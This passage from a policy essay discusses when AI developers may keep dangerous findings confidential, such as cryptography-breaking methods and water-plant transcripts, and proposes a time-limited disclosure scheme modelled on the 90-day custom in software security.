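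Developers can reply that leaks do real harm. A published method for breaking widely used cryptography would help criminals long before most organisations had replaced that cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding such weaknesses early and in private gives defenders time to act. This is a convincing reason for keeping methods, transcripts and weights confidential, but it weakens once the danger has passed.

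Security researchers have a custom that deals with much of this conflict. They commonly report a software flaw to its maker privately and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days, so that the maker has time to fix it but cannot delay endlessly. An AI developer could likewise tell a regulator or an independent evaluator what harm each secret prevents and when that reason should expire. For the water-plant transcripts, the date would depend on how quickly plants could repair their software. For the cryptographic methods, it could be years away, since even Britain's highest-priority systems have until the end of 2030 to move.
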